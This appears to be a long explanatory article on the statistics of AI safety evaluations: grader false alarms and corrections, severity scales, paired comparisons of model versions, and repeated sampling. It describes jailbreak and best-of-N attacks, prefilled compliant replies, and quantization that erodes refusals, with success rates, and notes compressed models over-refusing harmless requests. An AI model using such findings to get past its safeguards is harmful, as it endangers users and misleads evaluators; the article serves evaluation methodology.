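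These causes need to be handled differently. Flagging a refusal is a mistake by almost any standard. Passing a fake review may be a mistake or may reflect a narrower idea of harm, and people need to read the review to decide. The annotator's standard is also open to dispute, since one person labeled the responses and wrote the criterion after a trial round. Some of the problems may come from the set-up, because the HarmBench classifier read only the first 1,500 characters of each response and the prompt for Llama Guard 3 omitted its official list of hazards.

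Under every grader, the second attack was far more effective than the first, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. But the comparison between two models about a point apart depended on the grader.

### Scoring by severity

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Microsoft's Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) used an ordinal scale for both prompts and responses. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts on hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one, with no system prompt and with content filters off. Annotators then rated prompts and responses independently, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high), in each category.

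By the highest rating in any category, 61% of responses were less severe than their prompts, 36% were equally severe and 3% were worse.

| Response compared with prompt | Harmful prompts | Safe prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less severe | 763 | 0 | 763 (61%) |
| Equally severe | 83 | 364 | 447 (36%) |
| More severe | 8 | 32 | 40 (3%) |

Of the 447 pairs in the 36%, 364 were safe prompts that got safe responses. Only 83 responses matched the severity of a harmful prompt.

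A binary scale would have shown only that 141 of 1,250 responses (11.3%) were harmful. On the ordinal scale, 95 of these were low, 39 medium and 7 high. The prompts were rated too, and 32 of the 141 responses followed a prompt with nothing harmful in it, so a filter that checked only prompts would have missed them. Another 18 were harmful but milder than their prompts, and a binary score would count them as failures without recording the reduction in harm.

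The rubric rates content by how detailed it is. In one published example, the prompt stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument in early modern Europe. The model confirmed this and described how the device crushed fingers, which raised the violence rating from 0 to 2. In another, a user mentioned an interest in bondage, and the model's advice on doing it without injury raised the sexual rating from 2 to 3. The thumbscrew answer could have come from an encyclopedia, and many readers would consider the safety advice helpful. The 3% is therefore the share of responses that were more explicit than their prompts, but not necessarily more dangerous. Microsoft has not released the 1,250 pairs, so outsiders can't count how many of the 40 are like these two.

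The 3% is also not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and level. Two annotators independently labelled 571 of the pairs and settled disagreements with the help of two more reviewers. One annotator labelled the rest.

### A good grader and a rare failure

Suppose a model gives an unsafe response 1% of the time. The grader flags 90% of unsafe responses, which is its *sensitivity*, and passes 98% of safe ones, which is its *specificity*. Out of 10,000 responses, the grader would be expected to flag 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones.

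| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The evaluator reports an unsafe-response rate of 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and 198 of the 288 flagged responses (about 69%) are safe. The grader labels about 98% of all responses correctly, but safe responses outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on safe responses produces more flags than the unsafe responses do.

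In general, if $\theta$ is the true rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the expected reported rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

With these error rates, the grader overstates any true rate below one in six and understates any rate above it. Rates of serious failure in current models are mostly well below one in six, so the grader usually makes models look worse than they are. The overstatement also grows relative to the true rate as models improve. At a true rate of 0.1%, the threshold for AILuminate's top grade, the measured rate would be 2.09%, and 96% of the flags would be false. No model could show a rate below 0.1% with a grader that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses.

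The imaginary grader is fairly accurate. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had a sensitivity of 94% (45 of 48) and a specificity of 98% (972 of 992). Successes were more common there, at 4.6%, so only 20 of its 65 flags were false.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade their 1,250 responses in four categories, for a total of 5,000 ratings. Human annotators had rated only 146 of these above zero, meaning harmful. GPT-5 matched the human rating 93% of the time, but 233 of the 303 ratings it flagged as harmful (77%) were safe, and it missed 76 of the 146 harmful ones. Many errors involved educational explanations or harmless text containing alarming words. Adding examples from the data to the grader's prompt did not solve the problem.

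False alarms distort results most when a test counts an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, independently each time, then 100 safe responses to one request have an 87% chance of being counted as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

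The same audit collected more than 6,000 human labels and found that four automated graders did little better than chance on hard cases. The researchers had people label only responses that another grader had already flagged, which removed nearly all the easy refusals. The finding is still worrying because success rates are calculated by counting flagged responses.

### Correcting the reported rate

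An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, the correct 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem with rare diseases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders.

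Evaluators normally estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of responses that people have labelled by hand, and errors in those estimates affect the corrected unsafe rate. Suppose the sample contains 200 safe responses. A grader with a specificity of 98% should flag about four of them by mistake. If by chance it flags two, the evaluator will estimate the specificity at 99% and the unsafe rate at 2.1%, about twice the true rate. If it flags six, the evaluator will estimate the specificity at 97% and the unsafe rate at −0.14%, which is impossible.

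Lee and colleagues therefore provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. That may be precise enough for a test on which a third of responses fail, but it is useless for a failure rate of 1%. Their variance formula implies that an evaluator would need labels for roughly 10,000 safe responses to estimate a 1% rate to within 0.3 percentage points either way, which is so much labelling that people could reasonably grade the whole test instead.

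With the full records, reviewers can instead read all 288 flagged responses and discard the 198 false alarms. This leaves 90 unsafe responses, or 0.9%, which is much closer to the true rate than 2.88%. The result is a little low because the grader passed ten unsafe responses. Finding those is slow, because only about one in every 970 passed responses is unsafe, but a random sample of them would at least show whether the grader was missing a great many.

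*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a grader's errors once and using the same correction for every model can put the worse model ahead with high statistical confidence. Fiedler had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions, and the graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. The correction formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as they do for a grader that is nearly guessing, because the denominator approaches zero.

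The counts from Wan and colleagues show the same danger in a safety test. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama-3. Correcting both models' scores with the classifier's overall error rates changes the reported success rates from 4.4% and 1.9% to 6.9% and 2.4%. The annotator's figures were 4.2% and 5.0%, so the correction widens a gap that should disappear. Evaluators therefore need a separate labelled sample for each model to estimate the classifier's error rates on that model.

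A second automated grader can't replace the human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of requests on which the graders nearly always agreed and were mostly wrong. The scanners that search stored agent transcripts for bad behaviour are also graders and need the same checking.

### Are finer scores worth having?

An evaluator might rate responses from 1 to 10 to keep the detail that a binary score loses, but a grader may not be able to tell a 6 from a 7. The extra points on the scale would then record noise that could be mistaken for real differences between responses.

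There is decent evidence that numerical scores vary between gradings of the same answer and that graders agree more when they have fewer options. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models grade answers to 29 questions 50 times. About 45% of the variance in their numerical scores came from differences between repeated gradings of the same answer. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, tried several scales on 30 samples. Three graders gave exactly the same score 40% of the time on a five-point scale and 13% of the time on a ten-point scale. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, agreement between people and automated graders was about 20 percentage points higher with two grading options than with three.

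Some of the drop in agreement occurs because a scale with more options leaves more ways to disagree. Three graders picking at random would all give the same score 4% of the time on a five-point scale and 1% on a ten-point scale. When *PersistBench* counted nearby scores as agreement, the rate fell only from 70% to 63%.

Other experiments don't show a steady decline with finer scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve people and six language models score 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the people and the models was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so this tested the range of numbers more than the number of options. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found a modest gain in reliability from a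 five-point scale and no consistent further gain from seven points. Little of this work concerns safety. In the safety data from Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with the annotator better with the two binary prompts than with the two scales, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

An evaluator can turn a fine score into a coarse one later but can't do the reverse, which is a good reason to store the finer score. But the coarse score depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues got 4.6% or 1.3% from the same ratings with different cutoffs, and a company that chose its cutoff after seeing the results could choose the flattering one. Evaluators should fix the cutoff before the run and publish it with the score.

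A better way to get detail is to ask more questions and keep each one simple. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading rubrics, describes work in which splitting broad ratings into yes/no criteria significantly improved agreement between raters. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six jailbreak graders on two sets of human-labelled responses. The most accurate was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels 92% of the time on one set and 95% on the other, and it had the fewest false alarms. StrongReject, which checks separately for refusal, came second on both sets.

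This comparison only partly supports decomposition. JADES scores each sub-question on five levels rather than yes or no. The HarmBench classifier, which gives a single verdict, came close behind StrongReject. Each of the two datasets also came from a team that developed one of the six graders, in one case JADES, and that team may have built its own idea of success into the labels.

Separate criteria also make a grader's mistakes easier to find. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a language model graded responses against a checklist of 130 lines and made 85 errors. Five lines accounted for 25 of them, so an evaluator could start by rewriting those five. A single rating out of ten would have been just as wrong without showing the evaluator what to fix first.

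Some criteria will still be unreliable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the same responses into five languages to check whether each grader's answers stayed the same. For responses about violence and crime, most graders were consistent on whether the model had refused. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, one grader gave the same answer on refusal 99.9% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was zero because it almost always answered "no". Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of this advice as unsafe, while the other graders mostly passed it. Haiku's one-line explanations showed that it was applying a different rule, under which a language model shouldn't give such advice. A single safety score would have shown only that Haiku was stricter.

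## Comparing two models prompt by prompt

When a company updates a model, it usually reports how the failure rate changed. But two versions of a model can have the same failure rate and fail on different prompts, as Model A and Model B did in the ten-prompt test. An evaluator who has both logs can compare the responses prompt by prompt to find *flips*, the prompts whose result changed. A flip from safe to unsafe is a new failure, or regression, and the reverse is a repair.

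### Equal rates, 30 new failures

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. The old and new versions of a model each fail 50, including 20 items that both fail. A paired table has one cell for each combination of the two versions' results.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version unsafe | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

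Both versions have an unsafe-response rate of 5%, but 30 of the new version's 50 failures are on prompts that the old version handled safely.

The usual check for a change in paired results is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It ignores the 940 items on which the versions agree. If the update had no overall effect, each flip would be as likely to be a new failure as a repair, like a coin toss. With $b$ new failures and $c$ repairs, the test statistic is

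$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a large value is evidence of a net change. Here it is 0. The p-value, which is the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the update had no net effect, is 1.

This result is correct, since the records show no net change. But the test uses only the number of flips in each direction, so it would give the same result if the 30 repaired failures had been rude nicknames and the 30 new ones were instructions for explosives. Somebody has to read the new failures to decide whether they matter.

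A p-value of 1 doesn't prove that the true rates are equal. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, warns against treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. With 60 flips in 1,000 items, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.3 to +1.3 percentage points. The failure rate could have risen by one point, a fifth of its old value, without the test detecting it.

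Singh also measured how often flips occur when two models' scores are equal, using 1,707 public comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy of it, mostly on tests of knowledge and reasoning. (Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.) In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, and in 128 of those the two models still got different items right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, the copy lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. Exact ties are more likely on such a short test, as Singh points out, so this case is not typical.

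Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found flips in compressed models whose accuracy had barely changed, and proposed reporting the percentage of flipped answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, trace the term "negative flip" to 2021 work on image recognition and language processing. In one of their examples, from an update of the Qwen models, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version chose the howler monkey.

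### A real improvement with 15 new failures

Now suppose the old version fails 60 of the 1,000 items and the new version fails 35, because the update fixed 40 failures and introduced 15. The failure rate fell from 6.0% to 3.5%, and McNemar's statistic is $25^2/55 \approx 11.4$, with a p-value of about 0.001. The company can fairly announce an improvement, although 15 prompts that used to get a safe response now get an unsafe one.

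The records also make the size of the improvement more certain. Score each item +1 for a new failure, −1 for a repair and 0 for no change. The mean of these scores is the change in the failure rate, −2.5 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N}-\left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]}=\sqrt{\frac{0.055-0.000625}{1000}}\approx 0.0074,$$

or 0.74 points. A reader who has only the two rates must treat them as if they came from separate samples, which gives

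$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times 0.94+0.035\times 0.965}{1000}}\approx 0.0095,$$

or 0.95 points. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 1.1 to 3.9 points with the paired records and 0.6 to 4.4 without them. Separate samples would need about 1,660 items each to match the precision of 1,000 paired ones.

Pairing helps because some items are difficult for both versions. If failures were unrelated, the versions would share about two failures, but here they share 20. The difficulty of those items affects both failure rates and cancels out when the evaluator subtracts the scores item by item.

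*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. The gain can be much larger than in this example, where most of the failures flipped. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) consider a typical compressed model that gets about half the questions right and flips on 10% of them. Treating the scores as separate samples would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. With paired records from about 20,000 questions, they could detect a drop in accuracy of just 0.3 points.

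Both calculations need only the four counts in the table, which a company could publish without revealing any prompts. Outsiders still couldn't tell what the 15 new failures were.

### How the choice of items can reverse the result

Pairing works only if both versions answered the same items. Suppose an evaluator changes the mix of items in a test between two releases and gets these results.

| Unsafe responses | Old version | New version |
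|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests | 16 of 800 (2%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Requests for insults | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| All items | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) | 122 of 1,000 (12.2%) |

The new version is safer in both categories, but its overall failure rate is more than twice as high. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, and it occurs because both versions fail more often on requests for insults and the second test has four times as many of those requests. The mix of prompts can also change by accident, for example if connection errors remove many weapons items from one run. Singh found comparisons on a public leaderboard in which the original model and its compressed copy had no test items in common, and nobody could have noticed this from the scores.

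Using the same items for both versions prevents the paradox. But the mix of items still matters if an update makes a model better in one category and worse in another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned (trained further) on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model gave harmful responses much less often than the original on one safety test, SORRY-Bench, but more often on another, BeaverTails-Intent. An evaluator who pooled the two tests could make either model look safer by changing how many items came from each.

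Weighting failures by severity raises a similar difficulty. Suppose that in the earlier update, with 40 repairs and 15 new failures, all the repaired failures were insults and all the new ones were weapons instructions. If a weapons failure counts $w$ times as much as an insult, the new version is worse when $15w > 40$, or when $w$ is above about 2.7. This threshold can be calculated from the records, but no statistical test can establish how much worse a weapons failure is than an insult. Most people would probably put $w$ far above 2.7. For a closer pair, such as medical misinformation and hate speech, reasonable people could choose weights on either side of the threshold and disagree about which version is safer.

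### Safety changes after compression and after an update

People who run a chatbot on a laptop usually have a compressed copy, but the developer ran its safety tests on the original. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with copies that store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts, and a language model graded whether each response did what the prompt asked. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Kaya also reports the flips in each direction, so we can calculate the full table from these numbers.

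| | 4-bit copy complied | 4-bit copy did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 |

If compression had no net effect, a split as uneven as 54 to 13 would occur less than one time in a million. With a second grader, Llama Guard 3, the drop was 7.2 points. Even so, the compressed copy complied with 13 prompts that the original had not complied with.

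The copy was also not clearly safer. It refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, while the original refused 9.5%. This suggests that the copy had become more likely to refuse requests in that style rather than better at recognising harm, but the evidence is weaker because Kaya had not planned the comparison in advance.

In another test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and checked whether the model continued it. The original Llama and the 4-bit copy each produced harmful content on 172 of 562 prompts, but not on the same 172. The copy had 52 new failures, on prompts the original had handled safely, and 52 repairs, on prompts where the original had failed. For another model, Qwen2.5-3B, the same test found 68 new failures and 33 repairs, a net increase of 35 failures.

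Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed the KV cache, the data a model keeps about the conversation so far, without changing the model itself. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had refused before compression. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%, so an operator who monitored only perplexity would have missed the change. Their main measure, the percentage of refusals lost, doesn't count new refusals, so by itself it can't show whether a model refuses less often overall.

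Good scores for general quality don't show that a model is still safe after compression. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found nine compressed copies whose text quality held steady or improved by one common measure while their refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

These are all fairly small open models. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model in *RefusalBench*, giving three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus the same 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. The prompts come in sets of three that pose the same kind of task about a harmless, a borderline and a hazardous protein. In the newest version, 4.7, the score for telling hazardous topics from harmless ones was 65% lower than before, and the model had got no better at detecting the hazardous ones. A refusal rate over all 141 prompts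 couldn't show this, because it counts refusals of harmless and hazardous requests alike.

### Are the flips only noise?

The 30 new failures in the first example may have nothing to do with the update. A model's output is partly random, so two runs of the same version will also produce different results on some items. Perhaps both versions fail those items occasionally.

The evaluator can settle this by running the old version twice and counting the flips between the two runs. If there are about 60, as there were between the versions, the flips are no evidence that the update changed anything. If there are only 10, variation between runs doesn't explain most of the 60.

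Kaya made this comparison for the test with the supplied opening words. Two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. The 52 new failures and 52 repairs are therefore probably noise, as the sceptic argues. Noise doesn't explain the 54 to 13 split in the jailbreak result, because it would produce roughly as many flips in one direction as in the other.

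Turning off the random choice of words doesn't remove all the noise. When Kübler and colleagues did this and ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, 1.3% of the results still flipped. Changing the hardware or the software that served the model raised this to as much as 2.8%. These flips come from tiny rounding differences, which can change one word early in a response and then everything after it. Kübler and colleagues therefore object to measuring damage by the number of flips, as Dutta and colleagues had proposed. In their own tests, one compressed model flipped on 8.7% of items and lost no accuracy, while another flipped on 9.0% and was clearly worse.

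Flips can also come from the grader. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that compressing a small language model used as a judge changed 6.37% of its decisions but left its accuracy almost the same, with 94 changes in one direction and 96 in the other. An evaluator who switches to a new grader between two releases will count changes like these as changes in the model. Regrading the old responses with the new grader avoids this error.

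Repeated attempts can also help show whether a model's behavior on a single prompt has changed. If a prompt gets an unsafe response in none of ten attempts before an update and in nine of ten afterwards, the update almost certainly changed something. A move from one in ten to two in ten could easily be luck. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested this with ten attempts at each of 2,000 knowledge questions on Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1. A comparison based on a single attempt flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those (25%) showed no reliable change over the ten attempts. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that did change reliably. The 42% may be too high, because by the paper's numbers a shift of two answers in ten could count as reliable. If both versions get a question right half the time, chance alone will produce a difference at least that large in about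 half of such comparisons.

Even when a flip from safe to unsafe is noise, the new version did give an unsafe response to that prompt, and the old version might have given one on another attempt.

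## Repeated runs of the same prompt

The *per-item failure probability*, $p_i$, is the chance that a given model version with fixed settings responds unsafely when item $i$ is sent once. A test with a single attempt per item records only a pass or a fail, not $p_i$. An item with a 10% chance of failing will usually pass, and its record will then look the same as that of an item that never fails.

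Repeated runs narrow the range of plausible values for $p_i$ slowly. After ten passes in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on $p_i$ is still 26%, and after 100 it is 3%.

The chance that $k$ independent attempts all pass is $(1-p_i)^k$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p_i)^k.$$

For an item that fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 1% in one attempt, about 10% in ten and about 63% in a hundred. The formula doesn't hold for an attacker who reads each reply and adapts the next attempt, because $p_i$ then changes between attempts.

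### Two models that both fail 1% of the time

Suppose two models, C and D, are run repeatedly on a test with 100 items. Model C fails each item in 1% of runs. Model D fails one item in every run and never fails the other 99. Both have an average failure rate of 1%.

| Attempts per item | Model C: items that failed at least once | Model D: items that failed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 on average | 1 |
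| 10 | about 10 | 1 |
| 100 | about 63 | 1 |
| 1,000 | nearly always all 100 | 1 |

Model D's developers can read the one item the model fails, work out why the safeguards miss it, and train the model on similar requests. They may also find that the item is broken.

Model C needs a remedy that applies to every response, such as a filter that checks outputs before the user sees them, because its failures are not confined to particular items. If its developers see item 37 fail and train the model on it, the item will pass a single retest 99% of the time even if the training did nothing, so they will probably think they have fixed it. A filter that catches 90% of unsafe responses would reduce each item's failure probability from 1% to 0.1%, and about 10 items rather than 63 would fail at least once in 100 attempts. A limit on retries would also help with Model C, but not with Model D, where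 the first attempt already produces an unsafe response.

A model's failure probability $p_i$ varies widely between harmful requests, and its distribution determines how fast failures accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose half of all harmful requests have produced at least one failure after 100 attempts each. If every request had the same $p_i$, only 0.1% would still have produced no failure after 1,000 attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead describe the variation in $p_i$ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. The share of requests with no failure after $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a $p_i$ close to zero. With $\alpha = 0.4$, about 20% of requests would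 still have produced no failure after 1,000 attempts.

Their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its average error was less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack against GPT-4.1-mini was behind another on the first attempt but ahead by the fifteenth.

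### What 10,000 attempts can find

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, using the most probable next word at every step. With random sampling and 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

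False alarms add up over this many attempts, as in the earlier example of 100 safe responses. Here, a grader that was wrong about one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the grader was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

The failure probability also depends on the exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial paraphrases of each request. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator who finds that one wording almost never fails therefore knows little about how the model responds to other wordings of the same request.

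### The same 50 requests, 100 times each

Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller version of this experiment and compared graders. They sent 50 AdvBench requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B and collected 100 responses to each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. They counted a request as successful if any of its responses was successful.

| Grader | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
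|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | | about 42% |

The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the remaining successes. Safety training may make harmful answers rare without making the model unable to give them, so that enough attempts will produce one. Or a hundred attempts may produce more garbled text, some of which the grader counts as successful. They lean towards the first explanation because of the 50% and 42% figures, but call it a hypothesis.

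The 50% is weak evidence by itself. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.7% of safe responses would produce the same figure from a model that never gave a harmful answer. The manual reading is stronger evidence, and its results mostly matched Qwen3's on the requests that Qwen3 had marked as successes. But the reading relied on subjective judgment, without written criteria.

Several people could resolve much of the doubt about whether the flagged responses are harmful by labelling them with a shared rubric and counting the harmful ones for each request. Garbled text could explain a single borderline answer out of 100, but it would be unlikely to explain twenty usable ones. The published percentages can't distinguish these cases because they count a request the same way whether it succeeded once or twenty times.

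### Counting only attacks that succeed every time

An attacker who needs one harmful answer benefits from every retry. Someone who wants to know whether a jailbreak is reliable might instead measure the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, which is $p_i^k$. For a prompt that works half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9%, and the chance of ten successes is 0.1%.

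In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a strict criterion of this kind, which counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if the grader returns a verdict of "harmful" in all $k$ evaluations. They ran four published attacks, each with five random seeds, on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as graders. From $k=1$ to $k=10$, the attack success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they examined. For the PAIR attack, it fell from 96% to 80%.

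This drop came entirely from the grader. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the grader's temperature to 0, the success rate at $k=10$ was the same as at $k=1$ in every combination. When they raised it to 1.0, the rate for another attack, Crescendo, fell from 86% to 32% at $k=10$. The experiment therefore measured how consistently Llama Guard judges a response, not how often a model would give a harmful response again. The paper opens with a jailbreak that works on only five of ten attempts. Finding out how common such jailbreaks are requires generating new responses and grading them.

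Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success and recommend using more than five verdicts. But requiring all the verdicts to agree can understate success. If a grader recognises a harmful response 90% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row for only 35% of harmful responses, and the other 65% will count as failed attacks. Taking the majority of ten verdicts would classify nearly all harmful responses correctly.

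The size of the test is also unclear, because one passage mentions a set of 10 prompts while the appendix on confidence intervals uses 1,000. With 10 prompts and five seeds, a success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of at least 11 points. The finding that the effect disappears at grader temperature 0 is therefore better supported than the exact number of points lost at higher temperatures.

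### These items or similar items

A failure rate can measure how often a model fails on the items in a test, or estimate how often it would fail on other items of the same kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-3. The report calls performance on the fixed test *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all similar items *generalized accuracy*.

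The two questions involve different kinds of uncertainty. Let $V_b$ be the variance of $p_i$ between items, and let $V_w$ be the variance between repeats of the same item, which is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. With $N$ items and $k$ attempts at each, the standard errors of the failure rate are

$$\text{these items: } \sqrt{\frac{V_w}{Nk}} \qquad\qquad \text{similar items: } \sqrt{\frac{V_b + V_w/k}{N}}.$$

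Models C and D are opposite extremes.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between items, $V_b$ | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Variance between repeats, $V_w$ | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Standard error for these items, 1 attempt each | 1.0 point | 0 |
| Standard error for similar items, 1 attempt each | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| Standard error for similar items, 100 attempts each | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |

The variances add up to the same total for both models. An evaluator with only one attempt per item can estimate only that total, so they can't tell the two models apart. Repeated runs let the evaluator estimate each variance separately. They also make the estimate of Model C's failure rate much more precise, but not the estimate for Model D, which fails the same item every time. To find out whether one bad item in 100 is typical for Model D, the evaluator needs more items.

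Evaluators often calculate a margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of items. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, this margin is valid for performance on similar items but too wide for performance on the test's own items. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test's items without enough evidence that they differ on similar ones.

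Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that other fields have long used. A simple version for failures is

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = a_m + d_i .$$

Here $p_{im}$ is the probability that model $m$ fails item $i$, $a_m$ is the model's general tendency to fail, and $d_i$ is the item's difficulty. The method assumes the difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution. It uses the item-level results to estimate each model's tendency to fail, each item's difficulty and the spread of the difficulties. Because it fits all the items together, its estimate of $p_i$ for an item with one failure in three attempts is below 33% if failures on most other items are rare.

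The NIST researchers applied the method to 22 models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower margins of error. It also revealed a difference between two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about a small table of data, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, performance varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question.

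None of the three tests measures safety, and the method relies on assumptions that a safety test could easily violate. A bell curve describes Model D poorly, because 99 items never fail and one always does. It is also unclear what counts as "similar items" when a team wrote the prompts to cover a list of hazards. At best, the results apply to other prompts the same team might have written, which may not resemble what real users ask.

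### What the log has to keep

To estimate $p_i$, an evaluator needs a separate record of every attempt, with its repeat number. Inspect keeps these records, but by default it averages over each item's repeats and then over items, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains. After 100 attempts per item, the headline score would be about 1% for both Model C and Model D. Inspect can also reuse saved responses to avoid paying for the same call twice. UK AISI includes the repeat number in the key that identifies a saved response, since without it ten "repeats" could be ten copies of one response.

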